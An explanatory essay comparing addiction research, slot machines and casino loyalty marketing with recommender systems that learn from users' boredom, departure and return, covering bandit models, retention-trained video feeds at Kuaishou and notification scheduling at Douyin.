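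In *Motor impulsivity but not risk-related impulsive choice is associated to drug intake*, rats earned cocaine on a progressive-ratio schedule. The first two infusions required one nose-poke each, the next required 2, then 4, 6, 9, 12 and so on, up to 1,647 for the thirtieth. A rat's breakpoint is the most nose-pokes it makes for a single infusion. A rat with a breakpoint of 95 has made 451 nose-pokes for 16 infusions. The requirement depends on how many infusions the rat has earned, but the schedule is the same for every rat, and the requirement does not drop if a rat loses interest.

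*Dissociable effects of cocaine and yohimbine on impulsive action and relapse* followed rats from first use to relapse. Over 16 sessions, the rats increased their intake to about 80 infusions of cocaine a session. After four sessions in which cocaine took increasing effort to get and two more at the usual effort, the researchers moved them to a different setting, where the lever no longer delivered cocaine. Their pressing declined rapidly over 17 sessions there. When the rats returned to the original setting, they started pressing again even though the lever still delivered nothing, and this took up to 14 more sessions to fade.

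The return of an extinguished behaviour is called reinstatement, and it is the usual laboratory model of relapse. In *A Novel Assay Allowing Drug Self-Administration, Extinction, and Reinstatement Testing*, mice that had stopped pressing for heroin began again after a dose of heroin, a cue they associated with it, a stress-inducing drug or the smell of a predator, but not after an injection of salt water.

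An animal can have a high breakpoint for a drug and still prefer another reward. Rats will work harder for cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin, but most take the saccharin when they can choose between the two. In a test described in *Is sweetened water solution more reinforcing than cocaine*, 24 of 29 rats did so. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* treats this as a problem for theories like Redish's, because cocaine raises dopamine far more than saccharin does. Redish suspects that the two tests engage different decision systems in the brain, and notes that a minority of rats choose cocaine even when saccharin is available. Either way, how long an animal keeps working for a reward depends partly on what else is available.

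### What abstinence can do

After someone stops taking a drug, withdrawal and tolerance fade. Sensitisation lasts much longer, and craving can be stronger after a month than in the first few days.

Abstinence can also leave the learned value of a drug unchanged. In the learning rule, V changes only when the person acts and sees what she gets, and a smoker who never lights up does not find out what an unrewarding cigarette is like. The rats in the extinction sessions kept pressing and learned that it no longer brought a reward, but even that learning did not carry over to the place where they had taken cocaine.

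A former smoker may feel a sudden urge to smoke when she smells smoke at a party, even though nobody put it there to tempt her. A drug cannot respond to a user's resistance, but the people who sell it can. A heroin dealer who calls a customer because she has stopped buying is an adaptive source.

### How fixed is a drug?

Drug products do change. Cigarette manufacturers chose tobacco blends, additives and filters with nicotine delivery in mind, and in 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction. Illegal sellers also change potency. Fentanyl largely replaced heroin in much of the United States during the 2010s. People also buy less of a drug when its price rises.

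The industry that sells a drug can respond to people who quit by launching a milder brand or cutting prices, but it does this over years and for whole markets, not for an individual smoker who is trying to stop. When smokers switched to low-tar brands, many puffed harder or more often to make up for the missing nicotine, so the users did much of the adapting.

### If the reward reacted

Habit theory would need the least revision to cover a reward that reacts to the user. Swiping is the same movement whatever video comes next, so the habit could form as easily in a fixed feed as in an adaptive one. But the habit would be harder to detect in a feed that replaced videos as they lost their appeal, because the test for a habit is whether the behavior continues after the reward has lost its value.

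A drug user who develops tolerance has to take more or find something stronger to get the same effect. An adaptive system could make that adjustment for its user, so that she never had to seek more herself. Incentive sensitisation would differ mainly in its cues. A former smoker encounters smoking cues largely by chance, whereas a system that sends notifications could learn when each user responds to them. This difference would matter only if videos sensitise people in the way drugs do, which the animal experiments with cocaine cannot establish.

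For a recommender system, the learning rule could stay the same, but the reward r would depend on what the user had done before, instead of being fixed or drawn at random from fixed odds. The learned value V might therefore never settle. Redish's D is harder to carry over, because videos contain no drug to supply it. *Disordered gambling* raises the same difficulty about gambling, because the model seems to limit addiction to drugs, yet people become addicted to gambling. Random wins keep producing errors, but once a player has learned the average reward, the positive and negative errors cancel out.

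An adaptive source could not imitate D for long by always beating expectations. With the numbers used earlier, keeping the error at 1 would require each video to be 0.2 points more rewarding than the last. If the first was worth 11 points, the hundredth would have to be worth almost 31. A system might still get some of the same effect by saving its best videos for times when expectations have fallen.

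Extinction would change the most if the drug responded to the rats' behavior. The rats stopped pressing because the lever no longer delivered cocaine, whatever they did. If it had delivered cocaine whenever a rat slowed down, the pressing might never have died out. But the cocaine would also have reinforced the pause just before it, so the rat might have learned to press less often to get more cocaine.

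## Gambling machines have fixed odds and adaptive marketing

Slot machines are a closer comparison for video feeds than cocaine is, because they contain no drug. The companies that own them also keep records on their customers and can change what they offer a player who is trying to stop, though her odds stay the same.

### How a machine produces a result

When a player presses the button, the machine takes a number from a random number generator. That number determines the result, and the spinning reels only display it. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) describes a typical generator as running continuously through about 4.3 billion values, at roughly 1,000 a second. Software scales the number to the range the game needs and maps it to symbols. For example, with numbers from 1 to 100,000 and a reel with 20 positions, each position could get 5,000 numbers.

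Great Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, describes a simplified machine that costs 50p a spin in *How can gaming machines meet their %RTP if they are random?* The machine has three reels with 20 positions each, so there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 equally likely combinations. Two positions on each reel show a bar, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations show three bars. The same is true of each of six other symbols, and the remaining positions never win.

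| Three of a kind | Prize | Winning combinations | Total prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | £250 | 8 | £2,000 |
| Stars | £75 | 8 | £600 |
| Bells | £45 | 8 | £360 |
| Melons, oranges, lemons or cherries | £20 | 32 | £640 |
| All wins | | 56 | £3,600 |

Playing 8,000 spins costs £4,000. If every combination came up once, the machine would pay back £3,600, so its return to player is 90 per cent. The designer could raise this to 92 per cent by putting a third cherry on one reel.

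The return is an average over many spins, often a million or more, and one player's results can be far from it. Three bars come up once in 1,000 spins on average, but they account for more than half of the prize money. Someone who plays 1,000 spins has a 37 per cent chance of never getting them, and players who don't get them get back about 40 per cent of their money on average.

Mapping also lets designers make the odds much worse than the reels suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* of the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's *Addiction by Design* (2012), a mechanical machine with 22 symbols on each of three reels hits its jackpot about once in 10,000 spins. A digital machine can show the same reels but assign fewer random numbers to the jackpot symbol, so that the jackpot comes up once in 20 million spins.

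### Why people keep playing

Slot machines are the standard example of a variable-ratio schedule, which gives a reward after a number of responses that varies around an average. Rats and pigeons respond quickly on such schedules, because any response might bring a reward and faster responding brings more rewards. They also keep responding long after the rewards stop.

When a machine stops paying, a player can mistake this for bad luck, and the less often the machine normally pays, the longer the mistake can last. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a machine is broken and will never pay again. If it normally pays on every spin, a single loss proves it is broken. If it pays on half of all spins, she needs seven losses in a row before a fault becomes more likely than bad luck. If it pays on one spin in ten, she needs 44.

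But the heaviest players may not be playing to win. According to Astral Codex Ten, the heaviest players in Schüll's book played to stay in "the zone", an absorbed state in which they forgot the rest of their lives, and some disliked winning because it interrupted them. Speed matters a great deal on this account, and the manufacturer Bally aimed for 3.5 seconds a game. At that pace, a player on the Gambling Commission's example machine would make about 1,030 spins an hour and lose £51 on average. The rhythm of play might then matter more than the random schedule of wins. Similarly, escape was the best predictor of addiction scores in a survey of social media users by Lehenbauer-Baum and colleagues.

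### Near misses and losses that look like wins

A near miss is a losing result that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. It doesn't help predict the next spin. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage people to keep playing and cost the machine's owner nothing, and many researchers have treated this as established.

The most cited experiment, by Kassinove and Schare, gave three groups of players near misses on 15, 30 or 45 per cent of spins. The researchers then removed all wins and near misses, and the groups played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins, respectively. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still cites this result as evidence that 30 per cent is the most effective rate.

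Pisklak and colleagues are sceptical, with good reason. The standard deviation in the 30 per cent group was 11.5 spins, larger than the average itself, so a few very persistent people could have produced the difference. When other researchers tried to repeat the result in three experiments, only one showed an effect of the near-miss rate, and there the most effective rate was 66 per cent. In another well-known experiment, by Cote and colleagues, people did play longer when near misses continued after the wins had stopped. But in the first phase every win had come straight after a near miss, and 9 of the 12 near misses (75 per cent) were followed by a win. It would therefore have been sensible to keep playing after a near miss. Ordinary slot machines do not link wins to near misses in this way.

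In Pisklak and colleagues' own tests, neither pigeons nor people persisted longer after near misses than after other losses. However, the method may be too insensitive to detect an effect of near misses. In the third experiment, pigeons learned that a particular picture meant food, and even that picture did not keep them responding once the food stopped.

Near misses affect how people feel. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies. In 10 of the 11 that measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, near misses produced large responses. Nine studies found effects on motivation to play or persistence. Players often found near misses unpleasant but still wanted another go, which is some evidence for Skinner's idea. However, most of these studies did not measure whether people went on to gamble more.

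Losses that look like wins are a newer feature. Many video machines let a player bet on 15 or more lines across the screen at once. In an example from Barton and colleagues, a player bets 75 credits and gets 30 back, and the machine plays much the same sounds and animations as for a real win, although she has lost 45 credits. Players tend to bet on as many lines as they can, and *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* reports that they then see more disguised losses than real wins. If 100 spins include 12 real wins and 18 disguised losses, a player who mistakes the losses for wins will think she won 30 times.

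Some players mistake disguised losses for wins. Beginners' skin conductance rises as much after disguised losses as after real wins, and people who see more disguised losses overestimate how often they have won. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sounds with negative ones, and players treated the disguised losses more like ordinary losses. In 2021 the Gambling Commission announced that it would ban online slots from celebrating disguised losses.

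The evidence that these losses mislead people is stronger than the evidence that near misses keep them playing. But both features work the same way for everyone, and a machine does not produce more near misses when a player is about to leave.

### The law on fixed odds

In Britain, an online casino may not change a game's odds to keep someone playing. The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), last updated in October 2025, require results to be "acceptably random". Under requirement 7A, "adaptive behaviour" is "not permitted", which according to the guidance rules out any automatic or manual change to the probabilities during play. The software also may not discard random numbers to get a different result. Under requirement 7D, an operator that wants to change a game's odds must normally take the game offline first and then tell customers about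 the change.

Under Requirement 7C, a game may not fake a near miss by replacing one losing result with another that looks closer to a win. Near misses that come from the random draw itself are allowed.

Nevada's rules leave more room for adaptation. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14, Manufacturers, Distributors, etc*, revised in August 2026, sets minimum standards for machines. These are in section 14.040, which the state last amended in February. Every bet must have a theoretical return of at least 75 per cent. A machine may not alter any of its functions based on its "actual hold percentage", the share of players' bets it has kept, so it cannot lower the odds of a payout after a jackpot or raise them after players have had a long run of losses.

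But the same section lets a machine choose which games to offer a player based on an "identifier", which is an objective, verifiable fact about a player or group, such as how often they do certain kinds of business, how much they spend or how skilled they are. Section 14.040 does not require the games to have equal returns. Suppose a machine offers one customer a game that returns 94 per cent of the money bet and another a game that returns 88 per cent. Over 1,000 one-dollar spins, the first customer loses $60 on average and the second $120, although neither game's odds have changed. The regulation is not evidence that casinos do this, but it allows a machine to choose games for a player much as a recommender system chooses videos.

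The Nevada Legislature's *NRS 463.15997* lets regulations allow payout percentages, or the outcome of a game, to depend on "nondiscriminatory identifiers", but Section 14.040 of the regulations applies identifiers only to the choice of games.

### Machines that adjust their own odds

Britain allows some machines outside the online market to adjust their odds. These "compensated" machines compare their recent payouts with a target return and slightly change the chance or size of the next wins. The Gambling Commission says it allows this because compensation spreads wins and takings more evenly, and because it helps complicated games, such as those in pubs, meet their target when the return depends partly on players' choices. A compensated game typically reaches its target within tens or hundreds of thousands of plays.

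Machines must state whether they are compensated or random, according to the Gambling Commission's *Return to player*. Machines in pubs are usually category C, with a maximum stake of £1 and a maximum prize of £100, and the Commission's *C gaming machines* sets no minimum return for them. Draft standards in the Commission's *January 2025 Gaming Machine Consultation* (2025) would also allow compensation in category B2 machines, the type once known for £100 bets in betting shops, according to the law firm Harris Hagan. Well into 2026, the Commission was still considering most of the consultation's proposals.

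A compensated machine adjusts its odds to its takings, not to the person playing. If a man loses £80 and goes home, the woman who plays next may get better odds. The belief that a machine is "due" to pay is wrong about random machines but partly true of compensated ones, though a player would need to know how much everyone else had lost to make use of it. In a quiet pub with one regular gambler, the machine would respond mainly to his losses, but still not to whether he was about to leave.

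### Offers that change with the player

The adaptive part of gambling is mostly the marketing. Schüll's *The Touch-point Collective* reported that by 2012 nearly 70 per cent of American casino customers belonged to loyalty schemes and gambled with a personal card. The card recorded every bet, win and loss, as well as how fast the customer pressed the buttons and what they ate and drank. The casino company Harrah's divided its roughly 40 million cardholders into 90 groups and marketed to each one differently.

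Harrah's had begun tailoring offers to individuals much earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2000 that the company's computers scored customers on how profitable they could be and produced "behavior modification reports", which recommended a cash offer for one slot player and a free hotel room for another. Harrah's could then use a customer's reaction to one offer to choose the next, whereas a slot machine's odds do not change in response to the player.

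Some of these offers were responses to resistance. Schüll's *Addiction by Design* describes how Harrah's estimated each player's "pain point", the loss beyond which she would leave unhappy and might not return. When a player got close to it, the casino sent a "luck ambassador", an employee with a meal coupon or another small gift. *Harrahs loyalty system* (2010), a blog post that quotes an unnamed source, says the company kept making special offers to customers who had stopped visiting, but with shorter deadlines, and acted early when loyal customers who were tired of losing considered switching casinos. The consultancy Olson Zaltman's *Harrahs Case Study* describes "real time loyalty and marketing interventions" meant to change guests' behaviour and get a larger share of their spending.

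These accounts come largely from the company, its consultants and people who admired its methods, all of whom had reasons to make the system sound clever. They are good evidence of what Harrah's was trying to do, but they do not show how many gamblers the system kept from going home.

Responding to departures can also be good for customers. Schüll tells of a casino where women under 30 left their favourite slot machines at the same time every evening and men over 50 took their seats. The managers found that the men were coming out of a nearby show and pestering the women. They created a protected area with the machines the women liked and advertised it to them by post, and profits soon passed their earlier level. The casino brought the women back by removing something they disliked. The managers could not have learned from the tracking software whether the women were annoyed, bored or trying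 to gamble less, so somebody had to go and look.

### Predicting who will leave an online betting site

Online betting companies can record every login, deposit and bet without a loyalty card. Many of them use churn prediction, which estimates how likely each customer is to stop using the service. A simple way to decide who should get a bonus is:

expected gain = (fall in the chance of leaving × future losses if the customer stays) − cost of the bonus

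Suppose a £20 bonus cuts any customer's chance of leaving by 10 percentage points. For a customer who would lose £600 over the next six months if he stayed, the company's expected gain is 0.1 × £600 − £20 = £40. For one who would lose £100, the company would expect to be £10 worse off, so it sends the bonus only to the customer who would lose more. The formula doesn't include addiction, but it will often select people with gambling problems because they tend to lose more than others. The calculation is also the same whether a customer is leaving because he has found a better site or because he has promised his family to quit.

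In 2021, The New York Times reported on a British man who had quit gambling after heavy losses on Sky Bet, a betting service. Records of his data labelled him as a customer to "win back". This is much closer to the worry about adaptive feeds than anything inside a slot machine, because the company was responding to his absence, and he had left because he wanted to stop.

The conditions on a bonus can also keep people playing. Harris Hagan gives the example of a £10 bonus with a 50-times wagering requirement, so the customer has to bet £500 before withdrawing any winnings from it. On a game with a 95 per cent return, £500 of bets costs £25 on average, which is more than the bonus. In the winter of 2025–26, the Gambling Commission capped the requirement at ten times the bonus, which would reduce the bets to £100 and their average cost to £5. The cap applies to every customer, but companies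 can still choose who gets a bonus.

### Evidence on marketing apart from the game

In 2025, researchers at Central Queensland University reported a randomised trial that measured the effect of betting companies' direct messages. Australian bettors who opted out of the messages placed roughly a fifth fewer bets than those who kept receiving them, spent roughly a third less and reported less short-term harm. Both groups could bet on the same events at the same odds, so the messages must have caused the difference.

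This evidence is better than the evidence for most claims about near misses. But the trial was short and small, and opting out removed generic messages as well as personalised ones. It does not show whether a bonus chosen for one person works better than the same bonus sent to everybody, or whether messages timed to a customer's attempt to quit are especially harmful. Testing both would require one group with personalised offers, one with generic offers of equal value and one with none, as well as a record of who was trying to stop. Companies often run similar comparisons to improve their marketing, but they rarely measure harm or publish the results.

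Courts have begun to deal with personalisation more directly. In January 2025, the High Court in London ruled in favour of a recovering gambling addict, known in the case as RTM, who had sued the company behind Sky Bet. The judge found that the company had profiled him and sent him targeted marketing without valid consent, because although he had formally agreed, his gambling problem had undermined his ability to choose freely. The first-instance ruling concerned consent and did not establish how much of his gambling the marketing had caused. In April 2025, the city of Baltimore sued the American betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel, alleging that they used customers' data to identify and target people with gambling problems. The allegation is not itself evidence, but the lawsuit could force the companies to disclose internal records that researchers never get to see.

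Operators reply that the same data help them protect people. Without records, a company could not notice that a customer's deposits had tripled or that she had started playing all night. Astral Codex Ten reports that some casinos use loyalty cards to find problem gamblers and send counsellors to talk to them. According to the law firm Wiggin, since February 2025 online operators in Britain have had to check customers for financial vulnerability once their net deposits reach £150 in a month. British rules also require operators to stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm.

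The reply is correct that data can be used to find people at risk, and a ban on collecting it would make this kind of protection impossible. But a company that can find these people may not act to protect them. Larger deposits and longer sessions can raise both a customer's risk score and the customer's estimated value to the company, and the company decides which takes priority. The American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade body, has maintained that the problem lies within individuals rather than in the products. A company that believes this has less reason to change its marketing than to offer optional tools such as spending limits, which a game designer in Schüll's book compared to "seatbelts that you can refuse to wear". Operators could support their case by publishing how many customers received a bonus in the week after being flagged as at risk.

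## How recommenders learn from boredom and departure

A betting company can predict which customers are about to leave and send them a bonus. Recommender systems can respond to boredom and departure with every item they show, without anyone deciding that a particular user is worth keeping. Researchers often model this kind of learning as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of that choice.

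The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to play them to find out which pays best. Here the recommender system is the gambler, the user is the machine, and her clicks, time spent and return visits are the payouts.

### Options, rewards and regret

Suppose a video app can show a user baking, travel or dog videos, and she would finish 50 per cent of the baking videos, 60 per cent of the travel videos and 40 per cent of the dog videos. The system does not have these figures. If it always shows the type that has done best so far, which researchers call exploitation, a few lucky early results could leave it showing only baking. If it tries the other types to learn more about them, which is called exploration, it will show her some videos she likes less.

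Regret measures what this ignorance costs:

regret = (number of choices × average reward of the best option) − expected total reward

Over 300 videos, a system that always showed travel would get 180 finished videos on average. One that showed each type 100 times would get 150, a regret of 30. One that tried each type 20 times and then correctly settled on travel would have a regret of 6.

A common method, the upper confidence bound algorithm, takes the average result of each option, adds a margin for uncertainty and picks the option with the highest total. Each option's margin shrinks as its results come in, so the algorithm gives rarely tried options another chance but soon drops the bad ones. Its regret over T choices grows at worst roughly with the square root of T. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 videos after a million choices, or a thousandth of a video per choice.

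The regret in this formula is the operator's, not the user's. The formula counts it as a success when a user finishes every video, even if she wishes the next morning that she had gone to bed earlier.

The algorithm personalises its choices by estimating the reward of each option given the context, which is the information available beforehand, such as the time of day, the user's last few skips and what similar people watched. Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme* (2020) describes how the language-learning company did this with its practice reminders. Its engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and found that the best wording depended on the language being learned. "Time for [language]" worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English.

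A basic bandit algorithm assumes that an option's average reward stays the same however often the system picks it, and that there will always be a next choice. These assumptions fail when users get bored with an option, which lowers its reward, or leave, which ends the series of choices.

### Satiation that builds and fades

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, gave each option a satiation level that rises when the system shows it and falls when it does not. Without the random noise in the full model, the rule is:

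satiation now = γ × (satiation one step ago + 1 if the system showed this type then)

enjoyment = b − λ × satiation

Here b is how much the user enjoys the type when it is fresh, γ (gamma) is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, and λ (lambda) is how strongly satiation reduces her enjoyment.

If every type has the same b, γ and λ, the best plan is to rotate through them. A system can do this without knowing the three values by always picking the type that is most enjoyable at that moment. If the types differ, this rule can fail, because it is sometimes better to hold back a favourite until its appeal has recovered further. In one simulation with five options and 30 steps, finding the best plan took 1,610 seconds, while planning up to 15 steps at a time took less than two seconds and did almost as well.

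When the values are unknown, the researchers' algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, shows each type many times in a row, estimates from the falling rewards how fast satiation builds and fades, then plans with those estimates. Its regret grows roughly as T to the power of two-thirds, so it is about 10,000 after a million choices instead of 1,000. The algorithm has to bore the user to make these estimates, which a commercial feed could hardly do for long. *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2021) studies a more general version, in which an option's reward drops after use and can recover in any pattern.

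Duolingo faced the same problem with its reminders. Its engineers suspected that a reminder would be most persuasive the first time a learner saw it, and their data confirmed this. An ordinary bandit algorithm would have found the best reminder and sent it repeatedly, so theirs lowered the score of any reminder the learner had seen recently. They spaced out the repeats with the same forgetting curve that the company uses to model how learners forget words.

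Repetition can also make something more appealing. Agrawal and Tulabandula (2020), in *Learning by Repetition*, modelled a "wear-in" period, when repeating a recommendation makes people more likely to respond, followed by a "wear-out" period, when too much repetition makes them less likely to. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, considered users whose tastes depend on their own past choices. They prove that if a user's preference for an item broadly grows with familiarity and she gives more weight to recent choices, a recommender can eventually do about as well as if it could dictate almost any mix of items to her. Unlike the system in the satiation model, which follows the user's changing tastes, this one can also steer them.

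### One evening with three kinds of video

The satiation equations can show how much rotation might lengthen a session. Suppose baking, travel and dog videos are each worth 10 points to a user before she starts to tire of them. From one video to the next, 80 per cent of satiation carries over (γ = 0.8), and each unit of satiation lowers a video's value to her by 2 points (λ = 2). She closes the app when the next video would be worth less than 8 points, the value she places on an early night.

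| Video | Baking every time | Rotating three types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 8.40 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 7.12 (she leaves) | 10.00 |
| 4–6 | | 8.98 |
| 7–9 | | 8.45 |
| 10–12 | | 8.18 |
| 13–15 | | 8.05 |
| 16 | | 7.98 (she leaves) |

She watches two videos if the system repeats baking and 15 if it rotates between types. These numbers are very sensitive to the threshold. If she left only below 7.9 points, she would still watch two videos if the system repeated baking, but she would never leave if it rotated, because each type would recover just enough between showings.

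Every real user eventually leaves, but the user in this model can stay for ever because she tires of baking and never of watching itself. Suppose instead that sleep becomes more valuable as the night goes on, so that her threshold starts at 8 and rises by 0.1 with each video. Baking still holds her for two videos, but rotation now holds her for only six. Rotation helps a system much less when people leave because of the time than because they are bored.

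By assumption, the user leaves as soon as a video isn't worth her time, so she also gains from every extra video she watches. A longer session could harm her only if her threshold for leaving were wrong, for example because she undervalues sleep at midnight.

The little experimental evidence available does not clearly favour rotation. *WatchLens* (2026), which describes a platform for running video recommendation experiments, includes a case study with 1,000 popular short videos from five categories. People watched for longer when the page offered videos similar to the one they had just seen than when it offered varied ones. With varied suggestions they went back to the main feed more often, but they left the platform at about the same rate. Wear-in may have outweighed satiation over such short periods. *NEXT* (2026) reports a much larger test, with about 100 million users, that seems to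 favour rotation. Adding an AI model that works out what a viewer might want to see next raised watch time by 0.53 per cent and the number of different videos people saw by 0.51 per cent. But the new suggestions may have been better, and people who watch more will usually see more different videos anyway.

### Users who leave for good

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, let users quit. The system recommends a category, and the user clicks on it with probability P. If she does not click, she leaves with probability Λ (capital lambda) and never comes back. Her chance of leaving in any round is therefore Λ(1 − P), so she stays for 1 / (Λ(1 − P)) rounds on average. Multiplying this by P gives the number of clicks the system can expect from her:

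expected clicks = P / (Λ(1 − P))

Suppose users click on gossip 60 per cent of the time, and half of those who don't click leave. Gossip then brings an average of 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 3 clicks per user before they leave. If users click on recipes 50 per cent of the time, but only a fifth of those who don't click leave, recipes bring 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 5. A system that maximizes the chance of the next click would recommend gossip, while one that maximizes total clicks before departure would recommend recipes.

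Exploration also becomes riskier, because a bad recommendation can lose the system a user as well as a click. The algorithm can learn from a user's final departure, but it can apply what it learns only to other users. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of users.

The problem is harder if users differ in ways the system cannot observe. In an example with two types of user, all of whom leave the first time they don't click, 60 per cent belong to a type that prefers the second of two categories. The best policy starts with that category and switches to the first after about seven rounds. Each click makes it slightly more likely that the user belongs to the other type, and by then the chance, though still below half, is high enough to justify switching. The system can therefore learn about a user from the fact that she has stayed. In this example, though, switching gains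 only about 0.00001 clicks per user compared with never switching, because hardly anyone stays that long.

Users in this model leave only after a failed recommendation, never because they have seen enough, have a train to catch or have promised themselves to quit. Operators' definitions of departure can be just as crude. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment in late 2025 with retention-focused recommendations on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform. Previously active users counted as lost if they did not return at all during the four-week test. By that measure, someone who found a job in the first week and stopped looking would count as a failure.

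### Users who withdraw and return

Most people who close an app do come back. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, allow for this with two probabilities:

chance that a current user continues = f(x)

chance that an absent user returns = (1 − c) × f(x)

Here x is the running total of a user's good and bad experiences, and f is a function that never falls as x rises. The number c, between 0 and 1, represents friction that makes returning less likely than staying. Each item brings the platform some revenue and also changes x. An extra advertisement, for example, can earn money but lower x by annoying the user. While the user is away, the platform earns nothing and cannot change x.

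Calvano and colleagues simplify the problem by treating an absence as a delay before the next payment. Later payments are worth less to the platform, so a user who is likely to stay away makes all future revenue less valuable. If f has k levels, their algorithm finds the best plan in a number of steps proportional to k². A platform that does not know its users' f can also learn a plan from the total revenue each user brings. With three kinds of content, its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of users.

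Their most surprising result is that users can be better off when it is harder to win them back. In their example, a dissatisfied user leaves for good, a moderately satisfied one continues with a probability of 60 per cent and an enthusiastic one with a probability of 99 per cent. Revenue loses 10 per cent of its value with each step of delay. Suppose that each visit normally earns 1 unit, and that the platform can make a moderately satisfied user enthusiastic by giving up 4 units on her first visit. It could also squeeze 5 units out of that visit and lose her. The total value of each strategy is:

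| Strategy | No friction (c = 0) | No return after leaving (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her moderately satisfied | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Make her enthusiastic first | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Squeeze her once and lose her | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The platform does best to leave a user moderately satisfied if she returns easily after leaving, and to win her over if she would never return.

Calvano and colleagues point out that an app with push notifications may have less friction than a website without them. In their model, a platform that gets better at bringing people back may therefore have less reason to please them. They call x satisfaction, but their calculation requires only that a higher x makes a user more likely to stay or return, so x could equally represent the pull of a habit or an unfinished story.

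### What short-video platforms train for

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained its recommender directly on how soon people come back. When a user asks for more videos, other models predict eight responses to each candidate, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. The retention policy sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each response. The system adds up the weighted predictions and shows the six videos with the highest totals.

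When a user leaves Kuaishou, the recommender system measures the time until she opens the app again. Its policy learns to minimise the sum of these gaps, with later gaps counting a little less, and also gets some credit for watch time and interactions. Kuaishou trains separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active users return so much sooner that they would otherwise dominate the training.

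In a simulation, a simplified policy designed to shorten only the next gap between visits brought users back after 2.001 days on average. One that also accounted for later gaps brought them back after 1.961 days, and the full system after 1.892. In a live test against Kuaishou's earlier method, people opened the app 0.45 per cent more often after about 100 days, and the number of daily users was 0.2 per cent higher. The share who returned the next day rose by 0.053 per cent. Cai and colleagues consider even 0.01 per cent significant for this measure on such a large platform.

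Retention often reflects satisfaction. But the gap between sessions also gets longer when a user goes on holiday or decides to use the app only at weekends, not just when she dislikes the videos. The recommendation policy learns to shorten the gap in all three cases. The method corrects for the expected gap after each session, which removes some of the noise, but it doesn't account for why the user stayed away.

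More recent tests use similar measures. *SWIM* (2026) describes a new way for Kuaishou to choose between about 70 possible lists of videos. In a seven-day test, the method increased time spent in the app by 0.351 per cent and a seven-day retention measure by 0.048 per cent. Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of over two hours a day in the app. The extra time is only about 25 seconds a day per person, but it would total about 2.8 million hours a day across all users.

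*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) lists retention, time in the app, watch time, views, likes, follows, forwards and comments as measures of "user satisfaction", although none of them involves asking users whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that learns from users' questionnaire answers as well as their behaviour. In a seven-day test, both time in the app and satisfaction in the questionnaires rose. This is encouraging, but the important case for dependence is when the two conflict, and an average over all users cannot show which the system would then favour.

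A platform can also encourage return visits by using what people have deliberately chosen. Pinterest, where people save images called pins, tested a recommender that predicts which pins users will save and later revisit. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited pins rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. Someone who returns to cook a recipe she saved is using the service as she intended, which is much less certain of someone who merely reopens a video app.

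### Learning when to send a notification

A feed can only influence someone who has opened the app, but a notification can reach her after she has left. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Horizon, a machine-learning platform developed at Facebook, decides whether to send one. A model estimates the total future reward if the system sends the notification and if it drops it. The probability of sending depends on the difference:

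chance of sending = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of sending − value of dropping))

If sending and not sending a notification have equal value, the chance of sending it is 50 per cent. If sending is worth one unit more, the chance is about 73 per cent. A controller keeps the total number of notifications close to that of the previous system, so the new system mainly changes who gets them and when. It retrains every day on the results of its own decisions, and its advantage over the old system grows as it retrains.

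Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, goes further. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe software that decides whether to send a notification now and also when to consider the next one. It aims to maximise:

user becomes active − λ × user turns off notifications

The weight λ, which the operator can adjust without retraining, determines how much a lost permission counts. In training it ranged from 0 to 1. Even at 1, it is worth sending a notification that raises the chance of a visit by five percentage points and the chance of a lost permission by one point.

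In a 14-day test, the new system increased the number of days on which people used Douyin by 0.2843 per cent and reduced the number who turned off notifications by 1.9089 per cent. Gaps of less than 20 minutes between notifications became 36 per cent less common, and the share of people getting more than 30 notifications a day fell by 9 per cent. Learning from users' resistance can thus make a system less annoying, and most users would probably call these changes an improvement.

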